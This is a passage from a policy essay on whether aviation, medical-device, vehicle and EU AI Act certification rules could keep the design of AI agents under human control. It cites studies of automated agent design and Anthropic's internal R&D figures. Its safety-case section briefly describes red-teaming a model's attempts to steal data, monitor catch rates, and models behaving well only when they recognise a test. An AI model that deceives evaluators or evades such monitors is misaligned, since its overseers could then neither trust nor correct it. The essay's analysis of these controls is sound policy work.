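Part 21 gives EASA some control over who does a company's design work, while most of the other regimes apply mainly to the product. In the table, "purpose" covers a system's aims and limits, "process" covers its data, development and tests, and "mechanism" covers how it produces its outputs.

| Regime | Legal force | Understanding required | Who signs | When the system changes | AI agents as designers |
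|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA learning assurance | Concept papers, applied through special conditions | Purpose and process; mechanism "as much as practicable" | The applicant; EASA approves | The applicant verifies the retrained model again | Not excluded |
| FDA change plans | Binding once the FDA authorises the plan | Purpose and process | The maker, under its quality system; the FDA authorises the plan | Listed changes need no new application | Not excluded |
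| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Purpose, and the conditions that cause failures | The maker decides on release | The maker repeats the analysis | No specific guidance on AI tools |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Purpose and process, argued in a safety case | The maker and an assessor, who may be an employee | The maker updates the case and its indicators | The maker considers errors in its tools |
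| European vehicle approval | Binding | Purpose, inputs and an outline of the software | The maker signs a safety statement; a national authority approves | The maker tells the authority, which may retest | The maker names its tools |
| Aircraft design organisations | Binding | Purpose and process; mechanism too for conventional software at higher levels | Compliance engineers and the head of the organisation | The company may approve minor changes itself | The company verifies the output or qualifies the tool |

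Every regime requires people to know what a system is for, but none requires anyone to explain how a trained network reaches its outputs. Legally binding regimes do not always require more understanding than voluntary ones. Vehicle approval is binding but requires only an outline of the software, whereas a voluntary UL 4600 safety case can go much deeper. The regimes differ most in how they handle changes to a system. EASA wants each retrained model verified again before it flies, while the FDA can approve a series of updates before any of them exists.

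Much about certifying learned systems is unsettled, even in aviation. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a standards review that also uses expert interviews, describes current initiatives as fragmented and exploratory.

### Why companies might stop using human designers

If people design better agents than AI does, companies will keep human designers without a rule requiring it. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that people will design better agents. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning can make use of more of it. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers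 of positions overtook programs built around human strategy.

Sutton's lesson was about how AI systems solve problems. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) applies it to how people build agents. An agent consists of a trained model and a harness, the surrounding code that gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and checks. People have mostly written harnesses by hand. If the lesson holds here, programs that generate and test many harnesses will eventually produce better ones than people do.

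#### Tests of automated agent design

*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hand-built agent with five automated design methods on five simulated jobs, including customer service, online shopping and household tasks. The underlying model stayed the same, and each automated method had ten rounds to improve the harness.

| Design method | What it could change | Average score on five jobs | Customer service score |
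|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Nothing | 52.2 | 75.0 |
| SkillOpt | A document of written advice | 20.4 | 12.5 |
| Meta-Harness | The whole harness | 40.0 | 43.8 |
| AHE | Set parts of the harness | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| DGM-H | The harness and its own method of improving it | 62.6 | 59.4 |
| ADIAS | The whole harness, guided by a record of failures | 78.4 | 81.3 |

The best automated method won on every job, but the hand-built agent beat four of the five automated methods at customer service. ADIAS had only a small lead there. Judging by the scores, it appears to have completed 26 of 32 test tasks, while the hand-built agent completed 24. The hand-built agent also followed a general pattern published in 2023, so a specialist team might have built a much better one.

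ADIAS owes much of its success to a structure that people designed, which records each recurring failure, the evidence for it, the repairs tried and their results. In a crafting game, a version without this record never identified that a command was failing because it left out a quantity ("get quartz" instead of "get 1 quartz"). Across three of the jobs, removing the record cut the average score from 88.8 to 52.7. AI may therefore take over the design of harnesses well before it takes over the design of systems like ADIAS. Such a record could also help a certifier, since an engineer can read the reason for each change.

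Automated design also has to pay for itself. Let *C* be the one-off cost of an automated design. The hand-built agent costs *c*₁ per question and answers a share *a*₁ correctly, while the automated one costs *c*₂ and answers *a*₂ correctly. The automated agent's correct answers become cheaper once the number of questions exceeds:

*C* / (*c*₁*a*₂/*a*₁ − *c*₂)

Suppose the hand-built agent costs 1 cent a question and gets 60% right, while the automated one costs 1.1 cents and gets 72% right. The automated agent costs less per correct answer, so if designing it cost $15, it would pay off after 15,000 questions. At 1.3 cents a question, it would cost more per correct answer and never pay off. El and colleagues found a break-even point of about 15,000 questions on two of their four question sets, and none on the other two.

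That result is from 2025 and assumes that the hand-built agents cost nothing to design. In the example, $15 would pay for ten minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. A company that has to hire designers would therefore reach the break-even point much sooner.

Automated design needs a reliable score, which is a better reason to doubt the extension, at least in regulated work. Success in a crafting game is clear at once, but a hospital may not learn for months that an agent's advice harmed someone. An automated designer will improve whatever its test measures, so its advantage should be greatest where tests are quick and realistic.

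#### AI-led research at Anthropic

The clearest evidence of AI doing design work comes from AI companies. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The share was under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that "led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

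To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was, so the estimate came from the company's own product. AI could also lead many tasks without making research much faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

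Outsiders have had some access to Anthropic's internal evidence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined it for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

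Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the role left to the company's engineers: "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". In one trial, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, whereas two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

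This division of labour would easily satisfy most of the regimes in the table, because Anthropic's staff still decide what a system is for and how well it must perform.

### The market-gate argument

Certification could remove the commercial reason to automate design. An aircraft maker, for example, cannot sell an airliner without a certificate. If regulators certified only systems that people had designed, a company that handed the work to AI would save money but could not legally sell the result. Its rivals would face the same rule, so a company that kept its human engineers would not fall behind.

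Some people inside AI companies want a similar common limit on AI development. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated.

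A rule of this kind works only if cheating does not pay. Let *S* be what a company saves by secretly handing design to AI, *V* the value of being allowed to sell, and *q* the chance that the regulator finds out and withdraws permission. The company has a financial reason to comply if:

*qV* > *S*

If the saving is $20 million and market access is worth $500 million, the regulator has to catch more than 4% of cheats to deter them. But an AI-designed system can come with the same documents as a human-designed one. If inspectors cannot tell them apart, *q* is close to zero, and even the threat of losing a very valuable market gives little protection.

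#### Rules about products

The most basic objection to using certification to keep design in human hands is that it mainly governs products, not who makes them. AI can also produce the evidence needed for certification.

Part 21 partly answers this objection, because it already requires a company to prove that it has competent staff. A regulator could extend that approach by questioning the staff as well as reading their documents. An engineer who has only skimmed an AI's design will struggle to explain why the AI rejected an alternative. Examiners could start from Bloomfield's personal statements of understanding, but an AI could write those too, so the questioning would have to take place in person.

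#### Agents without certificates

Some agents can also be sold or used without certification. A hospital can use a general assistant to summarise records, and the exemption for decision support lets makers sell some clinical advice software without the FDA's permission. Aircraft certification does not cover an agent that schedules an airline's maintenance staff, because the agent is not part of an aircraft.

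Certified products can also contain models that AI helped to design. A medical device maker that rents a language model may have human engineers write all the code around it, while the model's developer leaves much of its own research to AI. The device maker's certificate does not cover that research. A regulator could require evidence from the developer, but a developer with a billion other users might give up the medical customer rather than provide it.

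Regulators can still control such an agent where it affects regulated work. They can limit which drugs it may renew, or they can require a licensed person to approve an aircraft repair. These rules keep people in charge of some of the agent's actions, whoever designed it.

#### Rivals under different rules

A company would gain little just by moving its design work to a country with laxer rules, because it needs approval where it sells the product. Tesla develops its driving system in the United States but had to satisfy the Dutch authority, RDW, to sell it in the Netherlands.

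Companies also benefit from laxer markets because they can launch there first. American drivers had used Tesla's end-to-end system for about two years before Dutch drivers got it, which gave the company money, data and experience. If Europe alone required human design, a company that automated design could improve its product elsewhere while a European rival waited. Mutual recognition creates another gap, because a company could apply to whichever authority asked the fewest questions about its designers.

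The same rule burdens some companies more than others. If human design adds $5 million to the cost of developing a product, that comes to $50 per unit for a company selling 100,000 units and $5,000 per unit for one selling 1,000. Companies that already employ many engineers might welcome the rule because it keeps out smaller competitors.

#### Lives lost to delay

If AI could design a braking system that saves 200 lives a year, a human design rule that delayed it by 18 months would lead to 300 deaths that the system could have prevented. Critics of drug regulation have long made this argument. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that stricter American drug laws had greatly reduced the number of new medicines and done patients more harm than good. But an FDA reviewer's refusal to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s spared many American children from severe birth defects.

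Neither example settles the question for AI, because the harm from delay depends on whether AI designs safer products than people do. Regulators can measure that in limited trials of road vehicles, but not for a flight control whose failure would destroy an aircraft. A rule requiring human design is therefore easier to defend where failures are rare and catastrophic than where outcomes can be measured quickly.

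### Whether the rules would last

Even a rule that covered every competitor could fail if governments weakened it when companies complained. The EU AI Act of 2024 is a useful test case because it contains a general duty of human oversight and legislators have already amended it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs, override it and stop it. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act addresses this by giving people power over an opaque system while it runs. A provider could still comply with Article 14 if an AI agent designed the whole system, including the stop button.

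#### Two routes into certified products

The oversight duty applies to medical devices. If device law requires an independent body to assess an AI device, the device is generally high-risk under the AI Act, and its maker must meet both sets of rules.

The Act applies to aviation indirectly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* amends EU aviation law so that when the European Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". An aircraft maker therefore has to meet the aviation rules, in which the Commission and EASA could adapt the oversight duty considerably. The Act applies to cars in a similar way.

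#### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act before its high-risk duties began to apply. The European Parliament had approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in areas such as hiring and education | Duties apply from August 2026 | December 2027 |
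| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Safety components | Broad definition | Usually excludes AI used only for assistance, convenience or efficiency, unless its failure endangers people |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
| Machinery | The Act's high-risk duties apply directly | The Commission writes matching duties into machinery law |
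| Aviation | Article 108 covers some rule-making powers | The same duty covers seven more articles |

Legislators said the reason for the delay was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some of the other changes matter more for human control. The provider determines a system's intended purpose, so it has some influence over whether its AI counts as a safety component. The duty on staff knowledge came closest to requiring human understanding, but companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

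The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where product law protects people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements. It may limit the article on human oversight, among others. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the products this could affect. The Commission must not reduce the overall level of protection, but it will have to judge whether an older device rule is equivalent.

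The amendments also give companies an incentive to sell early. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling that type without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design.

Legislators kept some protections despite heavy pressure to weaken them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament wanted to move all the product laws to the route now used for machinery, but the final text moved only machinery. The Commission had proposed dropping companies' duty on staff knowledge altogether. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a before-and-after list, lists 11 changes, none of which rewrites the oversight duty. The law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so legislators were willing to tighten the rules where the victims were easy to identify.

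Safety rules can also become stricter after a disaster. In December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress increased the FAA's control over the company employees who check designs on its behalf. A rule requiring human design would have weaker political support than either example, because its benefit would be the absence of accidents, while companies could point to its costs every year.

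### Safety cases for frontier models

If certification of aircraft and devices cannot reach general agents, regulators could apply similar methods to the frontier models inside them, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The most developed proposals involve safety cases. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer might make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
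- The controls around the model would stop it.
- The model could cause a catastrophe, but its developers have good evidence that it will not try.
- Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

A developer can support the inability argument by testing whether the model can do dangerous tasks, but the argument stops working as models improve. The argument from controls resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's guard. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched an example in which a red team makes a model try to steal data and measures how often the safeguards catch it. The developer does not have to explain how the model works, but it must believe that the red team attacks at least as cleverly as the model would.

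Judging by Anthropic's figures, people can do little of this checking themselves. The company's live monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them, IT之家 reports. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, went to human reviewers. Software has to check the rest, so a safety case based on these controls would depend mainly on how well the monitors work.

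The argument from trustworthiness requires something close to an understanding of how the model works, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Developers cannot yet reliably provide that understanding. The argument from AI advisers relies on AI for part of the safety judgement, so a rule that accepted it would move authority away from people.

Frontier models also lack the defined operating conditions that make other safety cases manageable. The maker of a driverless taxi can describe its roads, weather and speeds, but a general agent may both write software and answer medical questions. Developers could write a separate case for each use, but that would leave out the uses they did not expect.

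Most current rules also do not require regulators to approve such a case before a system goes on the market. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI report a model's risks to the EU's AI Office before releasing it, but they do not have to wait for approval. Requiring approval would give regulators much more power over AI companies, but it would still not require the designers to be human.

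### What an effective rule would have to say

A rule that protected human design authority would have to regulate design decisions directly. For a hospital agent that renews prescriptions, for example, the rule might require people to decide the agent's goals, its tools, the drugs it may handle, the data it learns from, the order of its checks and its pass marks. AI could suggest options, but a named person would have to choose between them and record why.

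Requiring a designer's name on a form would not ensure that the designer controls the design. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) distinguishes formal responsibility from having the time, information and technical means to control an outcome. It recommends establishing who defined a system's priorities, who approved them and who had the power to change them. For the prescription agent, the rule would have to give the named designer enough time to study the work and the right to reject it. It might also limit how much AI-generated design one person could approve in a month.

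Examiners could then test the designer's understanding. They might describe 20 patients the designer has not seen and ask the designer to predict, without AI help, whether the agent will renew each prescription. If both answers were equally likely, someone guessing would get at least 16 right about 0.6% of the time. The examiners could also propose a change to the agent and ask what it would then do. Passing would be much stronger evidence than a signature that the designer knows the system well enough to predict its behavior.

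A good engineer could pass such a test for the harness, but probably nobody could predict every relevant answer from the language model inside it or explain how the weights produce those answers. Regulators would have to choose between banning such models from regulated work and accepting them as components inside a harness that people designed. Accepting them would preserve human authority over the agent's goals, permissions and limits, but not over much of its reasoning. UpDoc, the cleared insulin adviser, already has a similar structure, with a conventional program setting the dose.

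The rule would also have to cover products designed abroad and updates. Countries could recognise one another's approvals only if they examined designers equally strictly. Enforcement would need surprise visits. If inspectors examined a tenth of products and detected half of the AI designs among them that companies had passed off as human, they would catch 5% of cheats. That would be just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example, where market access was worth 25 times the saving.

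Requiring humans to design agents would be expensive. Companies would pay engineers for work AI could do faster, regulators would need examiners with the same rare skills, and small companies would struggle most. Products might also be worse. On the household tasks in the ADIAS study, the hand-built agent failed 29% of the time and the best automated design failed 6% of the time. A specialist team could probably narrow that gap, but in a hospital even a small remaining difference could harm many patients.

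Regulators could exempt AI-designed systems that demonstrably save lives. That would reduce the harm to people, but the exemption would apply wherever AI proved to be the better designer, which is where companies have the most reason to replace human designers.
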